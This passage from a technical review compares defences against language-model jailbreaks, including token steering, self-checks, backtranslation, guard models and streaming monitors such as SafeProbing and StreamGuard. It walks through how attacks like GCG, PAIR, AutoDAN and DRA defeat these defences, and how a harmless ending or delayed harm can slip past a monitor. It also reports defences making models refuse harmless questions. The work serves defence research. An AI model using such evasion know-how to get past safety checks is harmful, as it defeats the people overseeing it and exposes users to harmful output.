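Even very small models could therefore restore refusals in a much larger one. With speculative decoding, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote about 1.5 times as fast as without a defence. But these success rates are seriously limited because the judge searched for refusal phrases and the models wrote only 32 tokens per answer in the attack tests. Any harm later in an answer went uncounted.

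The paper also reports excellent results on GPT-3.5, a closed model whose five most likely next tokens were visible to outsiders. Four of the five rows of results, including the one for no defence, are identical to those for Qwen2-7B. This is almost certainly an error, so it is unclear how well the method works on closed models.

### After the opening

Because SafeDecoding stops after two tokens, it can't react to anything later. The 31 of 250 answers mentioned earlier that refused and then complied are an example of this failure. Zeng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their pilot study. In the bakery example, it corresponds to the 2% of cases in which the recipe follows "Sorry". An attack that raised this figure would weaken the defence without changing the first word.

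Starting an answer like a refusal makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed but doesn't always stop them. Wang, Liu and colleagues made models begin their answers to 100 jailbreak prompts from the internet with "I'm". The attack success rate fell from 85% to 19% on Qwen2-7B, but only from 85% to 38% on Vicuna-7B. SecDecoding probably has the same limit because its steering fades, but its own tests ended after 32 tokens, too early to tell.

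Steering for longer can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Wang, Zhu and Cheng gave TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the kind of recovery training that Qi and colleagues developed, then used it as the expert for Llama-2-13B in SafeDecoding's formula. They started the answers with 20 harmful tokens. Llama-2-13B didn't recover reliably when α was small, and its score on school mathematics problems dropped sharply when α was large. This was partly because the expert was much smaller than the model it was steering, and much worse at mathematics.

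RDS should be better at recovering from a bad start, because it reconsiders every token. This is inferred from its design and from examples such as the one about the car. Zeng and colleagues didn't test RDS on answers that began harmfully.

### When no candidate is safe

All these methods choose from a list of candidates, which may contain nothing suitable. If the bakery's chatbot has written "Our secret ingredient is" and its three most likely next words are "cardamom", "ground" and "green", RDS can only choose among different ways of giving the secret away. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit but don't measure how often it occurs.

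SafeDecoding has a related problem because it keeps only tokens that rank high enough in both models. It drops a refusal word if the original model gives it a very low probability, however high the expert ranks it. Wang, Zhu and Cheng respond by switching between two kinds of candidate list. Their program tracks how often the combined model keeps the tokens that the small expert proposes. If it keeps most of them, the request is probably harmless, and the program uses the candidates shared by both models, with an exception that retains the large model's highest-ranked words. If it keeps few, the program combines the top candidates of both models into one longer list, so that the expert's refusals are always available.

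RDS also refuses a harmless question when all the model's top candidates begin refusals. The measured refusal rates fit this explanation. Llama-2 refused 64% of the XSTest questions both with and without RDS, and the rates for Qwen2 and Llama-3 didn't change either.

### Harm that the model doesn't recognise

Token steering strengthens a signal that some part of the system must already produce. That signal is weak in Dolphin, whose developers removed its refusal training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues had to rewrite the instructions Dolphin receives before every conversation to get any refusals for training the expert. Even then, the defended model answered 66% of the plain harmful requests from AdvBench. An attack that hides the request inside layers of fiction still succeeded 100% of the time, and GPT-4 rated the answers as more harmful with the defence (3.60) than without it (3.04).

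SecDecoding did well on uncensored models because its signal comes from the small pair. But it still fails if the small models don't detect that a request is harmful, because the difference between them is then too small to change anything. Wang, Liu and colleagues name this as the main limit of their method. It may explain why DAN prompts still succeeded 28% to 44% of the time. RAIN, which depends on the model's evaluation of its own text, also did badly on these prompts, but neither experiment isolated the cause.

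A jailbreak that makes a harmful request look ordinary to the model could also disrupt the ranking that RDS relies on, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The RDS classifier was trained on 200 plain requests and had trouble with the misleading wording in XSTest. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained on some kinds of jailbreak often failed on others.

### Lower quality and more refusals

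Lee and colleagues describe over-refusal as a shared limit of decoding-level defences, but measurements for SafeDecoding vary widely. Zeng and colleagues found that it made models refuse 60% to 96% of harmless XSTest questions. Xu, Hu and colleagues measured refusal rates of 6.4% with SafeDecoding and 8.0% without it. The studies used different models and counted refusals differently, but the training of SafeDecoding's expert model probably matters too. That model learns only from refusals, so slightly more training could teach it to refuse everything.

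Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated SafeDecoding, but steered the first four tokens instead of two, required 15 shared candidates, and did little tuning. The uncensored Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 64.3% to 23.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2-7B's score fell only from 64.0% to 62.6%. Their version of MMLU scores a single token, the letter of the answer, which is among the tokens SafeDecoding steers. But scores for longer answers from Llama-3-8B also fell, from 4.36 to 2.74 on a five-point scale.

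SecDecoding reduced performance less, with an MMLU score of 63.6% on the same model. It still lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 51.9% to 43.2%. RDS lowered scores on the five-point scale by about 0.1 points with Vicuna-13B and 0.2 with Llama-2.

The original tests of SafeDecoding, RDS and SecDecoding include no adaptive attack. The SafeDecoding and SecDecoding tests used prompts generated or collected for particular models, not for the defences around them. Xu, Jiang and colleagues expect new attacks on SafeDecoding. As future work, they suggest choosing α and the number of steered tokens at random, so that an attacker can't plan for fixed values.

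## From judging the finished answer to stopping it midway, 2023 to 2025

Decoding-level defences fail when none of the model's candidate next words is safe. An output check can still block the whole answer. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the attack succeeds only if it produces a usable answer. The answer should also be harder to disguise than the prompt, because the attacker writes the prompt directly but can influence the answer only through the model.

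### Asking a model to check the answer

The simplest output check is to ask a language model whether the finished answer is harmful. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) put the answer into a fixed question and gave it to a second copy of the model, which had to say whether the text was harmful. The second copy doesn't receive the user's prompt, so it never reads added instructions such as a demand for a cheerful opening.

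The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B. Each model then checked its own answers and the other's, with the question placed either before or after the answer.

| Checker | Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught, question last | Harmless answers flagged, question first | Harmless answers flagged, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
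| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2 | Llama-2 | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 80% | 38% |

The order made a large difference to Llama-2. With the question first, it flagged even instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end greatly reduced these false alarms, but Llama-2 still flagged 38% of harmless answers, which is too many for a real service.

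Phute and colleagues conclude that the check reduces the attack success rate to "virtually 0", but the evidence is thin. The check missed one of 50 harmful answers, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 9%. They also picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama-2 by hand, which excludes doubtful cases like the bakery's vague recipe. They tried to reproduce GCG and failed, so the test includes no machine-optimised strings.

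Later results were mixed. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports that self-evaluation held up against such strings where Llama Guard failed, but that self-evaluation can itself be attacked. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), Wang, Bai and colleagues tested a similar check, in which each model rated the harm of its own answers. On Vicuna-13B it stopped only 30% of GCG attacks, though they add that the check needed more tuning than they gave it. Even so, a model that is bad at refusing harmful requests may also be bad at recognising harmful answers.

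### Guessing the request from the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues proposed backtranslation, which relies on the model's existing ability to refuse a plain harmful request rather than asking it to grade text. The model first answers the user's prompt. If it doesn't refuse, a second model reads the answer and guesses what the user asked, choosing the most harmful possibility if several fit. The first model then responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the program withholds the original answer and sends a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the user receives the original answer.

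At the bakery, the second model would read the recipe and guess that the customer had written "Give me the lemon cake recipe". The guess leaves out the customer's sentence about a cheerful opening, so the chatbot would begin its reply to the guess with "Sorry" 90% of the time. The attack produced the recipe 63% of the time in the earlier figures, so if the two steps are independent, the recipe would now reach the customer about 6% of the time.

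A wrong guess could make the program refuse a harmless request. To prevent this, the program calculates how well the guess S′ explains the first N tokens of the answer O:

fit = (1/N) × sum over i from 1 to N of log P(O_i | S′, O_<i)

If the fit is below −2, or a typical probability of about 14% per token, the program ignores the guess and returns the answer. This test recovers some of the quality lost to backtranslation. Vicuna-13B scored 6.80 out of 10 on MT-Bench without a defence, 6.11 with backtranslation alone and 6.34 with the test added.

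The researchers used PAIR, the automated attack that writes readable prompts, to search for prompts that worked on the undefended model. In a separate test, PAIR attacked the defended system and could adapt to it. The table shows defence success rates.

| Defence | GPT-3.5, fixed attack | GPT-3.5, adaptive attack | Vicuna-13B, fixed attack | Vicuna-13B, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% | 8% | 8% |
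| SmoothLLM | 70% | 28% | 76% | 2% |
| Paraphrasing | 78% | 64% | 80% | 4% |
| Model rates its own answer | 66% | 46% | 32% | 6% |
| Backtranslation | 88% | 76% | 94% | 56% |

On Vicuna, the adaptive attack made every other defence no better than none. Backtranslation kept more than half of its protection, which supports the idea that answers are harder to manipulate than prompts. The rates favour the defences because GPT-4 rated harm from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. The test used only 50 requests. Backtranslation succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of ten ready-made instructions placed in front of the request.

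The extra steps increased the average time per harmless prompt from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second reply after 20 tokens reduced this to 50 seconds, with little loss of protection. Twenty tokens are enough because refusals usually appear in the opening words.

Backtranslation fails on a model that doesn't refuse plain harmful requests. It may also fail if the attacker gets the model to write its answer in a cipher, because the second model can't infer the user's request from it. Wang, Bai and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks that use the model's internals.

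### Guard models as output filters

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats judging a prompt and judging an answer as separate tasks. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question contains nothing harmful for a prompt filter to catch, so the answer has to be checked too.

Llama Guard judges either the user's side of the conversation or the chatbot's, depending on its instructions. The probability of the first token in its verdict serves as a score, so an operator can set the score above which the service blocks an answer. During training, the researchers sometimes removed a harmful example's category from the model's list of hazards and relabelled the example as safe, which teaches the model to apply whatever list it receives.

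The researchers had a team label 13,997 prompts and answers, and kept a quarter of them for testing. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if some threshold catches every harmful answer without a false alarm. On answers, Llama Guard scored 0.953 and OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.769. But this comparison favoured Llama Guard, because the same team had labelled its training data and the test data under the same rules, and the rival tools had not been trained on those rules. The tests on outside data covered only prompts, and Llama Guard scored only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.

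### The Purple Problem

A defence can fail because it defines harm poorly or because it doesn't enforce a good definition. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) separated these causes by defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "purple", which leaves no room for dispute.

They trained three open models of about seven billion parameters to avoid the word, then added further defences. One was more training, this time on prompts that included GCG strings. The others paraphrased the prompt, put examples of refusals in front of it, or blocked improbable text. On ordinary questions about purple things, every combination kept the word out of at least 99% of answers. The researchers then designed an attack for each defence, with full access to the models. These are the defence success rates under attack:

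| Defence | Llama-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked prompts | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 10.2% | 37.5% | 17.9% |
| Refusal examples in the prompt | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 6.7% | 24.2% |

The strongest argument for output checks is that they can enforce a rule exactly, while defences that work on the prompt or the model's training only make a violation less likely. For example, a program that blocks every answer containing "purple" would enforce a ban on that word 100% of the time, whatever the prompt.

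The result says nothing about whether the rule is any good. Let H be the set of harmful answers and F the set that the filter blocks. A perfectly enforced filter still makes two kinds of error:

missed harm = answers in H but not in F

over-refusal = answers in F but not in H

Suppose the bakery's secret ingredient is cardamom, and its filter blocks every answer containing that word. The filter would stop the chatbot from telling a customer the price of a cardamom bun, but would let through an answer that describes the ingredient as the green pods people put in chai. With "purple", H and F are the same set, so neither error can occur.

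Kim and colleagues then used the definitions in real safety tests as filters. DecodingTrust, a collection of safety tests, counts an answer as toxic if Google's Perspective tool scores it above 0.5. By this measure, the share of toxic answers ranged from 32% to 92% across five models. Blocking every answer that Perspective scored above 0.5 reduced all five rates to zero, and the models' scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, didn't change. The drop to zero was guaranteed because Perspective was both the filter and the judge. The researchers argued that such a test can't reveal a bad definition.

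The HarmBench classifier, which uses another definition, did much worse as a filter. It blocked 64.3% of Llama-2-Chat's answers to SQuAD questions, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. Souly and colleagues found that this classifier had almost no average bias compared with human readers, but their comparison used answers to harmful requests. A filter has to read every answer, and ordinary users mostly ask harmless questions, so a classifier that judges well in an experiment can still work poorly as a filter in a service.

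### Delay or exposure

All these checks need the finished answer, so the service must either delay the reply or show it unchecked, as *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes. Suppose the bakery's chatbot writes 40 tokens per second and a reply has 400 tokens. If the service holds the reply until the check is complete, the customer waits at least ten seconds for the first word. If it shows each word as the model writes it, the customer can copy the whole recipe before the check begins, so removing the text afterwards achieves little.

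The service could also run an ordinary guard model on the partial answer. If the guard starts from the beginning after every new token, it has to process 1 + 2 + … + 400 tokens, or 80,200, to check a 400-token reply. Checking every 50 tokens reduces this to 1,800, but up to 49 unchecked tokens can then appear on the screen.

A more serious problem is that the guard was trained on complete answers. It can treat a partial answer as a complete one that ends oddly, and so may flag too few or too many. *AERIC* (2026), which proposes a rival monitor, tested two guards on partial answers to harmful requests. By the 64th token, WildGuard had flagged 12% of the answers and ShieldGemma-9B had flagged 20%. The unflagged answers were not necessarily all errors, because some may have contained no harm by then. Li, Sheng and colleagues instead found many false alarms in detectors they had trained themselves.

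### Labels for single words

The researchers trained the Streaming Content Monitor on partial answers. This required examples that mark where the harm occurs in an answer, so they built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers. They took answers from an existing collection, WildGuard, and had a model without refusal training write additional harmful ones. Three moderation tools, including Llama Guard, voted on whether the new answers were harmful.

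A language model then split every answer into sentences and labelled each one as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers used a part-of-speech tagger, a program that determines each word's grammatical role, to find the nouns, verbs and adjectives. They labelled these words as harmful and all other words as harmless. If the bakery's chatbot writes "Mix the butter with ground cardamom", then "mix", "butter", "ground" and "cardamom" are labelled as harmful, but "the" and "with" are not. "Butter" gets the label because it appears in a harmful sentence, even though the word itself reveals no secret. About a third of the words in the harmful answers are labelled as harmful.

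The researchers also tried two other ways of labelling words. One compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored one gave to each word, and the other had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the text harmless. A monitor trained on the part-of-speech labels separated harmful answers from harmless ones better than monitors trained on either alternative. This supports training on those labels, but doesn't show that they mark the right words.

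The selection of answers may also have made the task easier. The researchers kept a harmless answer only if the language model had labelled all its sentences as harmless, and the number of harmless answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245. If this rule explains the whole drop, it removed almost half of the harmless answers. Those it removed were the ones that sounded harmful, which a real monitor has to handle.

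### Two scorers and a consistency loss

The monitor, a modified version of the open language model Qwen2.5, runs alongside the chatbot. After each new token i, it reads the prompt and the partial answer, and a token scorer estimates the probability c_i that the answer is harmful. During training, a second scorer estimates this probability once for the whole answer, c_whole, at the last token. Both scorers use the same internal representation, so what the monitor learns about complete answers can also influence its token scores. This encourages the monitor to anticipate harm as well as detect harm that has already appeared, which the FineHarm labels describe.

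The training loss has three parts:

L = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_whole + β × L_logic

The first two parts penalise wrong scores for tokens and for whole answers, and α and β set the balance. The third part enforces a logical rule, which says that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. With c_max as the highest token score in the answer, it is:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_whole + c_whole × c_max)

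If the second scorer gives a leaked recipe 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If "cardamom" scores 0.95 instead, the loss falls to 0.05. The formula therefore trains the monitor to give a high score to some token that accounts for the harm.

The paper also states the reverse rule, that a harmless answer contains no harmful tokens, but this formula barely enforces it. When c_whole is 0.1 and c_max is 0.9, the loss is only 0.01, so the first part of the training loss has to prevent false alarms. The results for the largest monitor, which has seven billion parameters, are consistent with this. Adding the consistency loss raised the share of harmful answers it caught from 92.4% to 97.2%, but lowered the share of harmless answers it let finish from 99.3% to 97.7%.

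### Stopping after k flagged tokens

After training, the researchers remove the second scorer. The monitor flags a token if its score reaches a threshold θ, and stops the answer when it has flagged k tokens:

stop at token i if the number of tokens j ≤ i with c_j ≥ θ is at least k

The largest monitor uses θ = 0.7 and k = 4. Here is the rule applied to a reply from the bakery's chatbot, using invented scores and counting each word as one token.

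| Token | Score | Flags so far |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.10 | 0 |
| our | 0.05 | 0 |
| lemon | 0.35 | 0 |
| cake | 0.72 | 1 |
| needs | 0.40 | 1 |
| butter | 0.81 | 2 |
| flour | 0.85 | 3 |
| and | 0.20 | 3 |
| cardamom | 0.96 | 4, stop |

The rule stops the reply one word too late, unless the service holds back the token that triggers the stop. With k = 3, the reply would end at "flour" and the secret would be safe. With k = 1, it would end at "cake", but so would a harmless reply that began "Certainly, our lemon cake costs". In the researchers' tests, raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught from about 99% to 91%.

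The count of flagged tokens never goes down, so the monitor is more likely to wrongly stop a harmless answer if it is long. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless tokens, independently of one another, then with k = 4 it would stop about 1% of harmless 400-token answers and 57% of harmless 2,000-token answers. FineHarm doesn't test this well, because its harmless answers average only about 216 words, compared with 416 for the harmful ones.

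### How well the monitor worked

Li, Sheng and colleagues compared the monitor with detectors built on the same models but trained on finished answers. They ran each detector first on whole answers and then on partial ones, also with a threshold and a count. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of alarms that are correct and recall R is the share of cases found.

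| Size of model | Finished-answer detector, whole answers | Same detector, partial answers | Streaming Content Monitor, partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The largest detector's score fell from 92.75 to 78.60 on partial answers because of false alarms. It still caught 98.4% of the harmful answers, but it also stopped 36.8% of the harmless ones. The monitor of the same size stopped only 2.3% of the harmless ones.

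The largest detector may have raised those false alarms because it was reacting to the topic, which even a refusal often mentions in its first sentence. In FineHarm, 98.8% of the harmful answers and 37.5% of the harmless ones respond to a harmful request. A detector that ignored the answer and flagged every harmful request would therefore have almost the same error rates as the largest detector, and a macro F1 of about 78.3. The similarity could be a coincidence, and the smaller detectors stopped far fewer harmless answers. The monitor avoided these false alarms, so it must do more than recognise harmful requests.

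The comparison at seven billion parameters is also the most favourable to the monitor. The largest detector did worse on whole answers than the smaller ones, which suggests that its training had gone poorly. At the two smaller sizes, the monitor came very close to the detector's score on whole answers but didn't beat it. The largest detector's best settings on partial answers were θ = 0.9 and k = 10, the highest values tried, so higher values might have prevented more of its false alarms.

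On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. In a 400-token answer, that is 72 tokens, enough to list the ingredients of a cake. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens (40 of 400) and more than 80% within the first 30% (120 of 400), so up to one in five could run past that point.

The service can show text after a short delay so that users see less of an answer before it is stopped. At 40 tokens per second, holding back the latest 72 tokens would delay the reply by 1.8 seconds, and users would see none of an answer stopped at token 72. The service would still have to trade delay against exposure, but the delay would be much shorter than ten seconds.

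### Limits of the test

The training and test answers both come from FineHarm, so they share sources, a labelling model and the rule about nouns, verbs and adjectives. Li, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss subtler harm and that the monitor may fail on kinds of harm missing from the training data. The moderation tools that voted on the new answers are also imperfect, as Souly and colleagues' comparison showed for OpenAI's tool.

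*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor on FineHarm and tested Llama Guard on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful answers, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. The researchers attribute the difference to the monitor's training on FineHarm, but they didn't test the monitor on the conversations, so its performance on unfamiliar data remains unknown.

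Schirmer and colleagues also offer a more systematic way to choose the threshold. An operator collects n harmless answers, measures the share R that a threshold would wrongly flag, and picks the strictest threshold that satisfies:

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 harmless answers and a limit of 5%, the bakery could accept at most four false alarms among the 99. The average false-alarm rate then stays within the limit, provided that future harmless answers resemble the collected ones. The same method can limit missed harm, but attackers can break that guarantee because they have every reason to produce answers unlike those in the collection.

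The original tests of the Streaming Content Monitor included no adaptive attack. The new harmful answers came from a model without refusal training, which would tend to comply immediately. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) warns that an attacker who knows about a monitor could open with harmless text or delay the harmful part until after a checkpoint. The Streaming Content Monitor scores every token, so it has no checkpoint to wait out, but it may be less reliable when an answer turns harmful late than when it does so early.

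The 18% figure would be a poor measure of how well the monitor handles such attacks. If 200 harmless tokens came before the 400-token answer and the monitor still stopped 72 tokens into it, the stop would come after 45% of the text, although no more of the recipe had leaked. A better measure would count the tokens between the first harmful one and the stop, but that requires reliable labels for where the harm begins. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) calls FineHarm an important step towards such labels, but notes that its annotations are heuristic.

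## Monitors that use internal signals, sentences or forecasts, 2026

The Streaming Content Monitor is trained on labels for single words, which are hard to assign because harm usually lies in whole sentences. SafeProbing, which Zhao and colleagues published in January 2026, doesn't need word labels because it estimates the harm in a partial answer from how likely the protected model is to describe the text as illegal and unethical.

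### A warning that the user never sees

Jailbroken models sometimes write a complete harmful answer and then add a warning that the activity is illegal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm while it writes, but that its tendency to continue fluently suppresses the warning. A simpler explanation is that warnings often follow such text in the training data. Under either explanation, the probability the model assigns to a warning can help indicate whether the preceding text is harmful.

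SafeProbing interrupts the writing at some tokens, adds the neutral words "Note that this is" to a copy of the partial answer, and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If s is the neutral opening and d_1 to d_n are the tokens of the continuation, the loss at step t is:

loss(t) = −(1/n) × sum over i of log P(d_i | x, y_≤t, s, d_<i)

A low loss means that the model assigns the continuation a high probability. If the loss falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token, the program stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

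A cake recipe is neither illegal nor unethical, so the bakery would need other words, such as "secret and confidential". After "Mix the butter with ground cardamom", the chatbot might give these three words probabilities of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.40. The loss would be 0.74, and the program would stop the reply. After "We open at nine", the probabilities might be 0.001, 0.50 and 0.05, and the loss would be 3.53. Without the neutral opening, any comment would be improbable in the middle of a recipe, whatever the recipe contained.

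The wording makes a large difference. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was attacked with AutoDAN, the lowest loss in each answer averaged 0.58 for "illegal and unethical", 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". These figures come from answers to an attack, so they don't show how the phrases compare after harmless text.

### Training the probe

Fine-tuning makes the signal clearer. Zhao and colleagues took 600 answers from SafeRLHF, a collection that labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and added 200 ordinary answers and 100 refusals, all with the label "harmless". For each answer, they computed the loss L over the whole sentence "Note that this is illegal and unethical" and converted it into a score between 0 and 1:

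f(L) = 2 / (1 + e^(β × L))

Training then minimises the following, where the label is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one:

total = average of (f(L) − label)² + 0.05 × ordinary training loss

The ordinary training loss comes from another 100 everyday answers and keeps the model from changing too much. With β = 0.5, the setting for Qwen, a loss of 2 gives a score of 0.54 and a loss of 8 gives 0.04. Training therefore makes the warning more likely after harmful answers and less likely after harmless ones, but hardly changes the model where the warning is already very unlikely.

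The fine-tuned copy only does the probing and the original model writes the answer, so unless the probe stops that answer, the user gets what the undefended model would have written. Qwen's score on school mathematics problems stayed at 81%, and its average rating for general answers went from 4.64 to 4.63 out of 5.

Much of the signal was present before training. With the original Qwen as the probe and the same threshold, the average defence success rate over three attacks was 90.3%, compared with 93.1% after training. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, training raised the rate from 87.4% to 97.8%. Training also reduced the number of harmless XSTest questions the monitor blocked, from 23 to 18 on Qwen and from 17 to 11 on Mistral.

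### Comparison with older defences

For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues applied seven attacks to the 520 requests in AdvBench and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The probe checked a random 20% of the steps. The table gives average defence success rates for SafeProbing and four of the seven defences compared with it.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 12.3% |
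| SafeDecoding | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 44.2% | 26.2% |
| Self-examination | 80.1% | 93.6% |
| Backtranslation | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| SafeProbing | 95.1% | 98.2% |

The three defences that read the answer did far better than the other two. SafeDecoding did surprisingly poorly after its success in 2024, but several of the attacks are newer than the defence. Zhao and colleagues also had to train SafeDecoding's expert models themselves, because nobody had published any for Qwen and Mistral.

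Self-examination, the simple check from 2023 in which a model rates its own finished answer, came within five points of SafeProbing on Mistral. Its average on Qwen was lower mainly because of DRA, an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. Self-examination's defence success rate against DRA was 41.3%, compared with 95.6% for SafeProbing.

Scores from a second judge, GPT-4.1, support the ranking. On a harm scale of 1 to 5, Qwen's answers to three of the attacks averaged 4.61 to 4.89 without a defence, 1.80 to 2.47 with backtranslation and 1.26 to 1.82 with SafeProbing. SafeProbing also blocked fewer harmless XSTest questions than backtranslation, which blocked 37 on Qwen and 57 on Mistral.

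Results varied more on other models. On a smaller set of requests, SafeProbing's defence success rate against DRA was 75% on Llama-3.1-8B, 69% on Qwen3-8B and 61% on GLM-4-9B. The seven attacks in the main comparison include neither GCG nor any adaptive attack, so the results provide little evidence about machine-optimised gibberish or attacks tailored to the defence. PAIR's prompts, for example, were developed against an undefended Vicuna and then reused on the other models.

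### When to probe

Zhao and colleagues also varied how often the probe ran. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that builds a library of strategies, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request and embeds it in another task. The figures are defence success rates.

| Steps with a check | Qwen, AutoDAN-Turbo | Qwen, ReNeLLM | Mistral, AutoDAN-Turbo | Mistral, ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.7% | 20.4% | 15.2% | 0.8% |
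| End of answer only | 28.8% | 33.1% | 86.9% | 75.6% |
| 5% of steps | 93.1% | 81.5% | 98.8% | 93.7% |
| 20% of steps | 96.0% | 87.9% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

On Qwen, a single check at the end was almost useless against AutoDAN-Turbo. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The loss was 4.37 after a general introduction, fell to between 0.07 and 0.23 in the harmful passages, and rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph on how people can protect themselves. The words "Note that this is" seem to refer mainly to the latest sentences, so a harmless ending hides the harmful passages before it. In the bakery example, ending a full recipe with "Enjoy your cake, and do visit us again" could have the same effect.

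Other checks on finished answers don't necessarily share this weakness of the probe. Self-examination, which reads the whole answer at the end, had a defence success rate of 87.7% against AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen. Frequent checks also give the probe more chances to cross the threshold. A 400-token answer gets about 80 checks at the 20% rate, 20 at the 5% rate and one if the probe runs only at the end. The timing comparison has no over-refusal figures, so it's unclear how much of the gain would remain if all the settings blocked the same number of harmless answers.

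The gain on Mistral was much smaller because the final check already worked well. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, checking 5% of the steps added 12 percentage points on Mistral and 64 on Qwen. In the set of answers the researchers used to choose their settings, a final check caught all the harmful answers with Mistral but only 79% with Qwen. The fine-tuned Mistral may have been a better probe.

At the 20% rate, SafeProbing increased the time per answer by 48%, or 2.58 seconds. The 5% rate added 12%, compared with 30% for self-examination and 119% for backtranslation. It looks like the better choice for a real service, but it leaves longer gaps between checks. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a check, about 13% of 40-token stretches go unchecked, and 40 tokens are enough for a list of ingredients.

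### Reading activations during writing

SafeProbing estimates the model's internal state from the probabilities of its next words, but a monitor can also read the activations directly. In *Feature-Aware Malicious Output Detection and Mitigation* (April 2025), Dong, Li and colleagues described a small classifier that reads them for each token. They trained it on activations from the model's 15th layer, using 150 harmful and 150 harmless requests written by GPT-4.

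When the classifier flags a token, the program writes that token again after changing the activations h in layers 12 to 15:

h′ = h + α × v

Here v is the model's refusal direction, now used to turn an answer into a refusal, and α sets the strength of the change. The method combines a streaming monitor with a decoding-level defence. Steering only the first flagged token had little effect, so the program has to check every token and steer it if necessary. This fits the evidence that a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it.

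The method of Dong and colleagues reduced the share of Qwen2's answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful from 36% to 2% under AutoDAN and from 21% to 6% under PAIR. It did less well against an attack that adds harmful text from a weaker model and has the target continue it, where the share fell from 74% to 18% on Qwen2 and from 52% to 18% on Llama 2. Self-examination reduced the share to zero on Llama 2, but the model then answered only 32% of ordinary instructions, compared with 92% under Dong and colleagues' method.

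They argue that the classifier needs very few examples because harmful and harmless activations are so distinct. Their own figures are less clear, since 28.8% of answers to the continuation attack were harmful with the smallest training set, compared with 18.0% with the largest. Zeng and colleagues had found no such clear separation in the top layer, but the signal may be clearer in the middle of the model.

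A classifier of this kind works only with the model whose activations it learned from. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, make this objection to several systems, including ShieldHead and Kelp, which also attach small classifiers to the chatbot's activations. A bakery that rents its chatbot can't see the activations. The next three monitors read only the text, so they can protect closed models, but they still have to judge unfinished answers.

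### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba and colleagues propose StreamGuard, a monitor that predicts expected harm rather than judging the harm so far. Its main rival, Qwen3Guard-Stream, learns to find the first token at which an answer becomes harmful. This requires labels marking that token, which depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens.

To create a training target, the researchers took a partial answer, had four models write four continuations each, and scored the results with a guard model:

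target(t) = (1/16) × sum over m from 1 to 16 of Judge(x, y_≤t + continuation m)

Suppose the bakery's chatbot has written "Our lemon cake needs". If 12 of the continuations give the recipe and four continue with "two days' notice", the target is 0.75. Copying the finished answer's label would make the target 1 or 0, depending on which continuation followed. StreamGuard learns to predict these targets and, at the last token, the true label. In use, it stops the answer after two consecutive scores above 0.5.

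StreamGuard's forecasts depend on which models write the continuations. It flagged 93.8% of harmful answers on time when all the continuations came from Llama-3-8B, but only 85.9% when they came from Qwen2.5-7B. With the mixture of four models, it flagged 92.6% and raised fewer false alarms than with Llama alone. The forecasts could still be too high or too low for a chatbot that behaves differently from all four.

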